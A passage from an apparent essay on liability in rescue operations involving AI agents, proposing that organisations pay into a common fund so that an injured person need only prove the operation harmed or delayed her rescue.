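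Even a complete record does not help with the last row. If the photograph had been current and the agent and the coordinator had both judged it reasonably, the woman might still have lost her leg because the only crew was elsewhere. The organisations could agree before the operation to pay into a common fund for such cases, each in proportion to the work it takes on. She would then need to prove only that the operation had injured her or delayed her rescue, and the organisations could argue afterwards about whose agent was at fault.
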